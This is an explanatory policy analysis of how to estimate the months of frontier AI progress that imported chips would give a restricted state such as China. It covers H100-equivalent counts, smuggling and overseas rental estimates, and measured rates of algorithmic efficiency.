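# Estimating how many months of frontier AI progress an influx of chips would buy a restricted state

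## What the estimate measures and the terms it uses

A government considering whether to license advanced AI chips to a rival state wants to know how much sooner the chips would let the rival's best models reach a given level of ability. Analysts usually give the answer in months. They estimate the factor by which the chips would increase the rival's computing power, then how long the world's leading developers take to increase theirs by the same factor. An estimate of four months means the chips would help the rival as much as four months of progress at the leading companies.

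The main case is the US controls on chip exports to China, which began with a rule of October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses such exports, says in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the controls are meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. But by November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

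Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, describes US policy since 2022 as an effort to keep "as large of a lead as possible". By contrast, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials say the H200 sales will raise US chip-makers' market share and still preserve the US hardware lead. Critics warn of risks to national security. An estimate in months cannot settle that dispute, because it does not measure market share or how much a shorter lead would matter. But both sides make claims about the size of the lead, which can be estimated.

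Some analyses estimate only the effect on hardware. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a US technology policy think tank, estimates that without exports or smuggling the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio to 6.7 or less. Converting that change into a length of time requires several more concepts.

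### Compute and what developers spend it on

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model; people also use the word for the chips that do the calculating. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

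Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network to improve its outputs. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model its general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, as the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. Post-training then refines the model. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. Where software can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, the reward can come from an objective test.

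Inference means running a trained model, for instance to plan someone's trip. Over the past decade, most gains in ability came from larger training runs, and inference mattered mainly as a cost. Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, changed that. They need more compute each time someone uses them, and more during training to learn to reason well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use.

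*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a leading company's compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which includes both training runs and the experiments that find better methods. Doubling a company's chips therefore does not necessarily double the compute for its next training run, because the company may use the new chips to serve more customers. The simplest version of the estimate uses the total stock of chips as a proxy for training compute, which assumes that the split stays the same.

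### The frontier and the lag behind it

The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology advances. Measuring the frontier requires a narrower definition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as part of the frontier if it raised the highest level of capability when it was released. This definition excludes models that a company has built but not released.

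To rank models at all, one needs a scale that lasts. A benchmark is a fixed test with a score, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models approach full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's current version. The statistical model behind it, which Ho and colleagues set out, assigns each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty, and connects them like this:

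expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and each benchmark has its own slope, which controls how sharply scores rise around that point. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps determine the benchmarks' relative difficulty. This makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

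The fit doesn't use dates or training compute, but the capability of frontier models still rose along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This steady rate makes it possible to convert differences in capability into time. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of frontier progress.

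The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Points on this scale have no meaning by themselves, so a minister who hears that chip sales would close five points of the gap learns very little. A figure in months can be compared with the time other things take, such as building defenses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that measures against a harmful capability depend on the time between its discovery by the leading developers and its spread to irresponsible or malicious ones. A figure in months can also be compared directly with the existing gap. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

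A figure like "seven months" is only a rough conversion from index points. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That was 16 points above GPT-5, which came out about 13 months earlier, in August 2025. At that pace of 1.2 points a month, a gap of eight points is worth six or seven months. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones in the first months of 2026, the average gap was eight points and the average lag was four months. The likely reason is that the frontier jumps with each release, so a lag measured from release dates can differ considerably from one calculated from the trend line.

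Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, runs from 141 to 147, a range equal to about five months of frontier progress. The index may also understate the true gap, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks.

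### Effective compute

Physical compute alone predicts capability poorly across years. By Epoch AI's estimates the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute, yet its March 2025 version scores 137 on the index, against 126 for the GPT-4 of March 2023. Better methods and better data more than made up for the missing arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency is the name for this factor, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Effective compute multiplies the two:

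E = A × C

C is physical training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders' physical compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and their algorithmic efficiency threefold:

- Base year: A = 1 and C = 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so E = 2 × 10²⁵.
- One year later: A = 3 and C = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so E = 27 × 10²⁵.

The later training run does 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the base-year run, but it reaches a capability that would have taken 13.5 times as much with base-year methods.

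The formula can be pictured as a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Models trained with the same methods at different scales lie along a rising line. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in the essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes better software as a shift of that line to the left, so that any level of capability takes less compute than before. At a fixed compute budget, the same shift is a move upward, because the same chips now train a better model. Pilz and colleagues call the leftward move the access effect and the upward move the performance effect. A restricted state benefits from both. The access effect lets it reach last year's frontier with the chips it already has, but by then the leaders, who also get the performance effect and have many more chips, have advanced further.

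Ho calls the picture oversimplified, and two of the simplifications matter for chip exports. First, the old and new lines may not be parallel. If a method saves more compute at larger scales, no single value of A fits both a small developer and a large one. Second, the picture leaves out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without making a higher one achievable with the same compute, so it could in principle account for part of DeepSeek-V3's apparent efficiency. The term "algorithmic" is also loose, since Ho suspects that most of the gains come from better data. The rate at which A rises is very uncertain too. Ho's best guess is around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, while the illustration above uses threefold.

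### From chips to months

Pilz and colleagues start their account with money. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations yield. Under export controls, a company with money may still be unable to buy the chips, so the estimate here has to start with operations instead.

1. Count the chips that the restricted state would gain, leaving out any that merely replace chips it would have had anyway.
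2. Convert them into usable compute, allowing for the speed of each chip, the time it stands idle and the other work that competes for it.
3. Multiply by the algorithmic efficiency of the developers who will use them, which gives effective compute.
4. Compare effective compute with and without the new chips, and ask how long the frontier takes to grow by that factor.

The number of months gained doesn't depend on the state's algorithmic efficiency, A, because new chips change C and, at least at first, leave A unchanged. A state that goes from 100,000 chips to 200,000 of the same kind doubles its effective compute however efficient its algorithms are. If k is the factor by which the state's effective compute increases and G is the factor by which the frontier's grows in a year, the state gains 12 × ln k / ln G months. The illustrative rates above, 4.5-fold yearly growth in physical compute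 and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, are the reference case for later examples. They make G 13.5, so a doubling gains the state a little over three months.

The estimate therefore depends on the size of the infusion relative to what the state already has, and on how fast the frontier grows. The faster the leaders move, the fewer months a given shipment adds. The estimate also depends on how far the restricted developers share in the leaders' algorithms, although the formula has no term for this. At the illustrative rates, a developer with as many chips as the leaders but methods a year old has a third of their effective compute and is about five months behind, a software gap that chips alone would not close. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep some of their advances to themselves, and Ho regards it as plainly false that all companies have equally good software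 at any one time.

Months bought are months of frontier progress, and they match the rival's own calendar only if the rival's effective compute grows as fast as the frontier's. Suppose the rival's chip stock is fixed, so its effective compute grows only through better algorithms, threefold a year. Doubling its chips would let it reach any given level of capability about seven and a half months sooner. The frontier doubles its effective compute in a little over three months, so the chips would cut the rival's lag by that much on arrival. Estimates of months bought use this shorter figure.

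## Counting the compute that an inflow of chips adds

The compute multiple k is the factor by which new chips increase a state's compute. To calculate it, an analyst converts the chips into a quantity of compute, then chooses whether to compare that quantity with all the compute the state has installed, what it acquires in a year, or what one developer can use.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

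The chips in question differ in speed by more than a factor of ten, so analysts use a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines it like this:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The peak is measured in dense 8-bit operations, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second. In 8-bit arithmetic, each number takes up 8 bits of memory. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. "Dense" excludes a hardware shortcut that skips zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that don't support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

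A large shipment can amount to considerably fewer H100e than it has chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, which was slowed down to comply with US export rules. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so the purchase comes to about 224,000 H100e. Roughly 90,000 of Nvidia's much faster B200s would supply the same compute.

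Counting compute in 8-bit operations is a convention, and the ratio between two chips' speeds depends on the number format. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit, according to the figures in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The B200 can also perform 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a developer who can use the format gets 4.5 times the H100's top speed from a B200.

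Suppose a state has 400,000 H100s and acquires 100,000 B200s. Counted in 8-bit operations, k is 1.63, which gives a gain of 2.2 months at the illustrative rates. If the B200s are counted in 4-bit operations instead, k is 2.1 and the gain is 3.5 months. The larger figure is right only if the developers can train well in 4-bit. Before 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had found no evidence that anyone was making large-scale use of the low-precision features of Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200.

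Official figures can be ambiguous for the same reason. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit ones.

Arithmetic speed is also only one property of a chip. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units, often limits how fast it can serve a finished model. It ranks the chips differently:

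| Chip | Peak 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The H20 is the extreme case. ChinaTalk calls it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models, because Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but left it with a lot of bandwidth. If the state with 400,000 H100s bought 100,000 H20s, the purchase would add about five days of frontier progress by the H100e count, or a month if each H20 counted as one H100.

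The choice of unit also changes how fast the world's stock appears to grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold. H100e remains the better unit for pretraining, where arithmetic matters more, and the counts below use it.

A chip's rated speed is its maximum, and chips differ in how close they come to it. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the Ascend 910C, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes it is twice the 16-bit rating. That makes the chip equal to 0.77 H100e, but Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that put it at about 60% of an H100. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, and developers complain of frequent crashes. k wouldn't change if every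 chip in a country fell short of its rating by the same proportion, but the H100e count understates k if imported Nvidia chips come closer to their rating than the Huawei chips already installed.

Chips also take time to put into use after they are bought. Sales data record a chip when its maker delivers it to the immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. The data center may not be ready either. One building at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies on satellite images, dates the start of the building's operation to May 2026.

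### Choosing the denominator

A hypothetical state has 2 million H100e installed and expects to acquire another 500,000 over the next year. Its leading developer can use 200,000. A shipment of 500,000 H100e arrives. The conversion to months again assumes that the frontier's effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

| Compared with | Without the shipment | With it | k | Months bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
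| Installed stock | 2.0 million | 2.5 million | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| One year's new supply | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Leading developer, if it receives every chip | 0.2 million | 0.7 million | 3.5 | 5.8 |

All three rows describe the same shipment, so a claim that chip sales would "double China's compute" is hard to evaluate without knowing which compute it refers to.

The installed stock is the natural choice for a question about the whole country, because chips from earlier years still work, but the date at which it is counted matters. If the shipment arrives gradually over a year in which the stock would have grown to 2.5 million without it, k at the end of the year is 3.0 ÷ 2.5, or 1.2.

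Comparing the inflow with a year's new supply shows how much faster the state is adding chips. Using that comparison to calculate months bought exaggerates the gain because it ignores all the older chips. The exaggeration is smaller when more of the stock is recent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of all the computing power ever bought, compared with 20% for the hypothetical state at the end of its year.

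The argument for the third row is that developers, rather than countries, train models. But the result then depends on which developers get the chips. If the leading developer receives a tenth of the shipment, matching its existing share of the country's compute, it gains 50,000 H100e and its k is 1.25, the same as the country's. It gains the 5.8 months in the table only if it receives the entire shipment.

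### The baseline in late 2026

Since 2022, about seven times as much of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States (72%) as in China (about 10%, including the chips China makes itself), according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The ratio for new production is much larger. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, David Feith cites IFP's estimates for 2026, which put US production at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. US production is therefore 43 to 111 times Huawei's. This ratio leaves out China's other chip-makers and everything China imports or smuggles, so it is a better measure of dependence on foreign chips than of the gap in compute.

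For the size of the Chinese stock, ChinaTalk counted chips by how they were acquired, up to about the end of 2025:

- Legal purchases from foreign companies: about 460,000 H100e.
- Smuggled chips: about 452,000.
- Chips made by Chinese companies: about 904,000, of which Huawei accounts for some 700,000.
- Chips abroad that Chinese customers use remotely: about 1,026,000.

The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst, working independently, started from the compute needed to train and serve China's models and got nearly the same number. ChinaTalk still claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude.

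The count of smuggled chips is among the weakest parts of this calculation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100e. It lowers that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

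The detection rate is the biggest source of uncertainty in the first method, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics are a separate sign that the smuggling is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

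Epoch AI's median is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because of the conversion to H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 smuggled chips, which is 30% more than ChinaTalk's 216,000. In H100e, Epoch AI's estimate is 54% higher because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells.

Smuggled chips affect k even when the new shipment is legal, because they count toward the compute the state already has. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If smuggling added 290,000, a new shipment of 500,000 H100e would give a k of 1.34 and add 1.3 months of progress. If smuggling added 1.6 million, the same shipment would give a k of 1.18 and add 0.8 months. An analyst who believes that the controls leak badly should therefore expect each additional legal chip to add less progress.

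These stocks are also a year old. Epoch AI estimates that capacity at Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in mid-2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and expects it to reach 104,000 by the end of December. Any k calculated from the 2025 stock will therefore be somewhat too high, but there is no equally detailed count for the whole country in late 2026.

### Compute rented overseas

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips without bringing them into China, by renting capacity in, say, Malaysia and sending the work over the internet. US export controls generally permitted this when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, though they restricted certain uses and customers.

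Most counts do not credit a restricted state with the chips its developers rent abroad. Counts by location assign them to the country where they are installed, and Epoch AI's ownership figures assign them to the cloud company that rents them out. The largest item in ChinaTalk's count is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle, a US cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. An ownership count would assign those chips to Oracle, although ByteDance uses them.

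Leaving rented compute out of the denominator overstates the value of new chips. On ChinaTalk's figures, a shipment of 500,000 H100e adds 1.1 months of progress if the denominator is the 1.8 million H100e inside China, but 0.8 months if it is the full 2.8 million, including rentals. The numerator also needs correcting if Chinese companies respond to the shipment by renting less. If they give up 300,000 H100e of rented capacity, the shipment adds only 200,000 on net.

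ChinaTalk doubts that rented compute is much use for large training runs because of the delay in sending data between China and the data center, but this objection seems weak. The heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, so the delay hardly affects it. A likelier obstacle, raised in a reader's comment under the article, is that Chinese rules restrict sending users' data abroad. That would hinder some training and services but leave other work unaffected.

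Rented capacity may change quickly. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an October article on the Russian technology site ServerNews that relayed a South China Morning Post report, put it at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But the technology commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Washington and the US developers had moved in November to block overseas rentals along with smuggled chips. If all of the rented capacity disappeared, the formula would give a loss of about two months for the drop from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million.

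### Concentrating the chips in one project

The compute gap between developers can differ from the gap between countries. The Institute for Progress, in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026), estimates that the top five US developers have access to about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese developers. If that figure and Epoch AI's national shares covered the same chips, the share of US compute used by the top five US developers would be about 40% larger than the share of Chinese compute used by the top five Chinese developers. They probably don't cover quite the same chips, since access includes capacity rented abroad.

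Compute is harder to estimate for individual developers than for countries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a list of chip owners is little help in estimating how much they can use. Google owns its chips but divides them among its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

Blablová and Rahman describe China's AI industry as split among dozens of developers. They calculate that the country's Ascend chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, several hundred times the number used to train GPT-4. They still judge the chips insufficient for leading models, because so many companies share them, much of the capacity goes to inference, and large Huawei clusters have run well below their rated speed. A government could change the first two by allocating the chips differently.

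Suppose the invented state, with its 2 million H100e, faces a rival with 14 million. The rival's leading developer has 2 million and the state's has 200,000, so the gap is ten to one. The state then orders its companies to hand over half of the country's chips to a single project. The project has 1 million H100e, which narrows the gap to two to one, although the state has imported nothing. The project has five times the compute that the state's leading developer had, so k is 5, which is worth 7.4 months.

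Concentrating chips in the project also reduces how much a later import can add. A shipment of 500,000 H100e would have multiplied the developer's compute by 3.5, but it multiplies the project's by only 1.5, so it adds 1.9 months of progress instead of 5.8. The 5.8 months in the earlier table therefore include some progress that the state could have obtained by reallocating chips it already had.

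Pooling chips in one project has limits. The other developers would lose their chips and could no longer run experiments or serve customers. The rival can pool its chips too, and if both sides pooled everything, the gap would return to the national ratio of seven to one. The pooled chips would also be of different makes, use different software, and be spread across many places. A project of 1 million H100e would need about twelve data centers the size of Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China.

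A state may have enough chips for a single frontier training run even if it has far fewer in total than its rivals. If Horinger's 81,000 H100e worked on one model for 100 days at 30% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that China can reach a "critical mass" of chips for such runs despite a large overall deficit. It concluded that China had enough chips to match the largest US training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 GPUs, and could possibly keep pace as US clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000.

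The number of chips a frontier model needs keeps growing, however, and CSIS expects it to reach the millions by 2030 if trends continue. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. This puts Colossus 2 at about 1.2 million H100e. To match that one site, China would have to pool nearly two-thirds of the chips that ChinaTalk counted in the country.

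## Measuring how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

The examples so far assume that the leaders' algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Central estimates range from about 2× to 60× a year, and a higher rate raises G, the frontier's growth factor, so the same chips gain a state fewer months. If physical compute grows 4.5× a year, doubling a state's chips gains it 3.2 months when efficiency grows 3× a year, 2.2 months at 10×, and 1.5 months at 60×.

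### Two ways to estimate the rate

The more direct method is to pick a level of capability and track the smallest training run that has reached it by each date. In image recognition, for example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. This is a factor of about 44, or 1.7× a year.

Each model in such a series needs a release date, a capability score and an estimate of its training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks saturate, so a trend line may be based on only a handful of models. Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI gives an extreme example with just two. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, had similar capability and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the compute needed falls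 by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

The estimated rate also depends on the performance target the analyst picks. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, a study of image models, found that switching between an easy and a hard target could change the rate about tenfold. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach the hard target, so nearly all of the improvement would count as algorithmic.

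The second method fits an equation to many models at once. A simple version is:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + q

Here s measures how much capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of the software, meaning both methods and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δq ÷ s). This method can use models that set no record, but it needs the same three facts about each one, and its accuracy depends on how well the equation fits. Compute and software also improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. An analyst who sets s too low will attribute to software some gains that came from larger training runs.

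### The main estimates

The 3× figure goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used the second method. It took a standard formula for how a language model's errors in predicting text decline with more parameters and training data, and assumed that both became more effective at a steady exponential rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that, across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7× reduction a year. Ho's review rounds this to 3× and, using updated data, gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×.

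To separate the effects of compute and software, Ho and colleagues later estimated s from families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average value of s gave a rate of 6× a year. Llama 2 alone gave 4× and Llama 3.1 alone gave 20×. The Llama 3.1 rate was higher because capability rose less with compute in that family, so more of the improvement was attributed to software. Ho and colleagues distrusted this result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range was 1× to 50×.

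Comparing two OpenAI models requires less statistical modeling. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho estimates how much more compute would have produced the same improvement, based on how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The improvement was equivalent to increasing compute by 2× to 5× a year. This estimate comes from only one pair of models and one old test, and the compute involved is far below the frontier's.

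Another widely quoted 3× figure comes from a study of a different quantity, the cost of running a finished model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model processed on a benchmark by the lowest market price, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the cheapest models at each level of performance, the cost of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year.

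Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and from companies accepting lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided out the improvement in hardware prices. This left a fall of 3.2× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. When they included open-weight models that were never the best value, the estimate dropped to 0.85×, meaning costs rose slightly. Neither figure can be used as a rate of training efficiency, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

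Ho's best guess of 10× a year is a personal judgment rather than the output of any of these methods. Ho tries to include post-training in it, and writes that it might change from one day to the next. The guess has an 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year. Doubling a state's chips gives it 3.8 months of progress at 2× and 1.5 months at 50×.

### The frontier rate and the catch-up rate

Analysts use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates. The frontier rate is how quickly the leaders improve their own efficiency as they build models more capable than any before. The catch-up rate is how quickly algorithms reduce the compute everyone else needs to match a level of capability that somebody has already reached.

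The 60× figure is a catch-up rate from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an average of ten benchmarks and tracked the smallest training run to pass each of a series of score thresholds. The rates for individual thresholds ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and an average, weighted by Scher's judgment, of 57×. Taking other research into account, Scher expected about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

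A commenter under Scher's post objected that the result depended on models such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developer had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average fell from 60× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The average is therefore sensitive to which models are included. A rate in the teens has more support, since even this critic, asked for a forecast on the same measure, predicted that the compute needed would fall by about 13× in the next year.

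The critic still thought the measure overstated progress, partly because newer models often reason at length before answering. In Scher's own example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about 40× a year. But the newer model writes so many more tokens that it costs more to use.

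Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because followers can train on the leaders' outputs and know in advance that the goal is achievable. The frontier rate is also harder to measure, because it depends on how well old methods would have performed at a scale where nobody tried them. Researchers usually estimate this by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

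Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that, among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by a factor of 50. But progress at the frontier came mostly from scale. The best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times the training compute of the best one at the start, while efficiency gains common to all developers amounted to only 7.5×.

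The 7.5× gain works out to about 3.5× a year over the roughly 1.6 years between the midpoints of the first and last release periods, which is close to the 2024 estimate. But the regression shows the whole gain occurring by the first half of 2024, so a steady annual rate is a simplification. The data also exclude reasoning models and rely on outside guesses about how much compute went into several leading models.

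The formula for months bought should use the frontier rate, since G is the growth of the leaders' effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth at about 4× a year for training compute and about 10× for effective compute, which it calls conservative. That leaves 2.5× a year for algorithms. When effective compute grows 10× a year, doubling the chips buys 3.6 months. An analyst who put Scher's 60× into G would estimate that the chips buy about half as many months as in the reference case. Ho's 10× draws on evidence about both rates, so it may be too high for this purpose.

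The catch-up rate determines how long a state must wait to reach a level the leaders have already reached. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range of 3× to 60× a year when it warns that developers might eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. The upper end of that range is relevant to the warning because the warning is about followers.

Suppose a leader trains a new model with ten times the compute that a restricted state's developer can use. The developer's chip stock stays fixed, and it has access to the most efficient methods of the day. It can match the model once the compute needed has fallen tenfold, or fivefold if it doubles its chips:

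| Annual fall in compute needed | Wait with existing chips | Wait with twice the chips | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 18 months | 7.6 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 7 months | 3.0 months |
| 60× | 6.7 months | 4.7 months | 2.0 months |

Confusing the two rates is a more serious mistake here than in G. A government that used 3× would expect the rival to need two years to reach the capability, but Scher's median gives ten months.

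### What the measured rates leave out or mix together

Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, and that efficiency varied widely even among one company's models. The 2024 study, however, assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that a regression can misestimate algorithmic progress when the quality of developers' software is correlated with how much data they use. If developers with better software use more data, the regression attributes some of their software advantage to the data and underestimates progress. If good software instead lets developers manage with less data, the regression overestimates progress. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a moderate correlation produced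 an estimate of 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 study overestimated the rate of progress. In experiments that hold the algorithms fixed, an exponent that measures the benefit of more data is about 0.37, but the study's estimate was about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that the study overstated the rate about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn 2.7× a year into about 1.1×. The study's explanation for the discrepancy is the size of the models in its data, and Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass.

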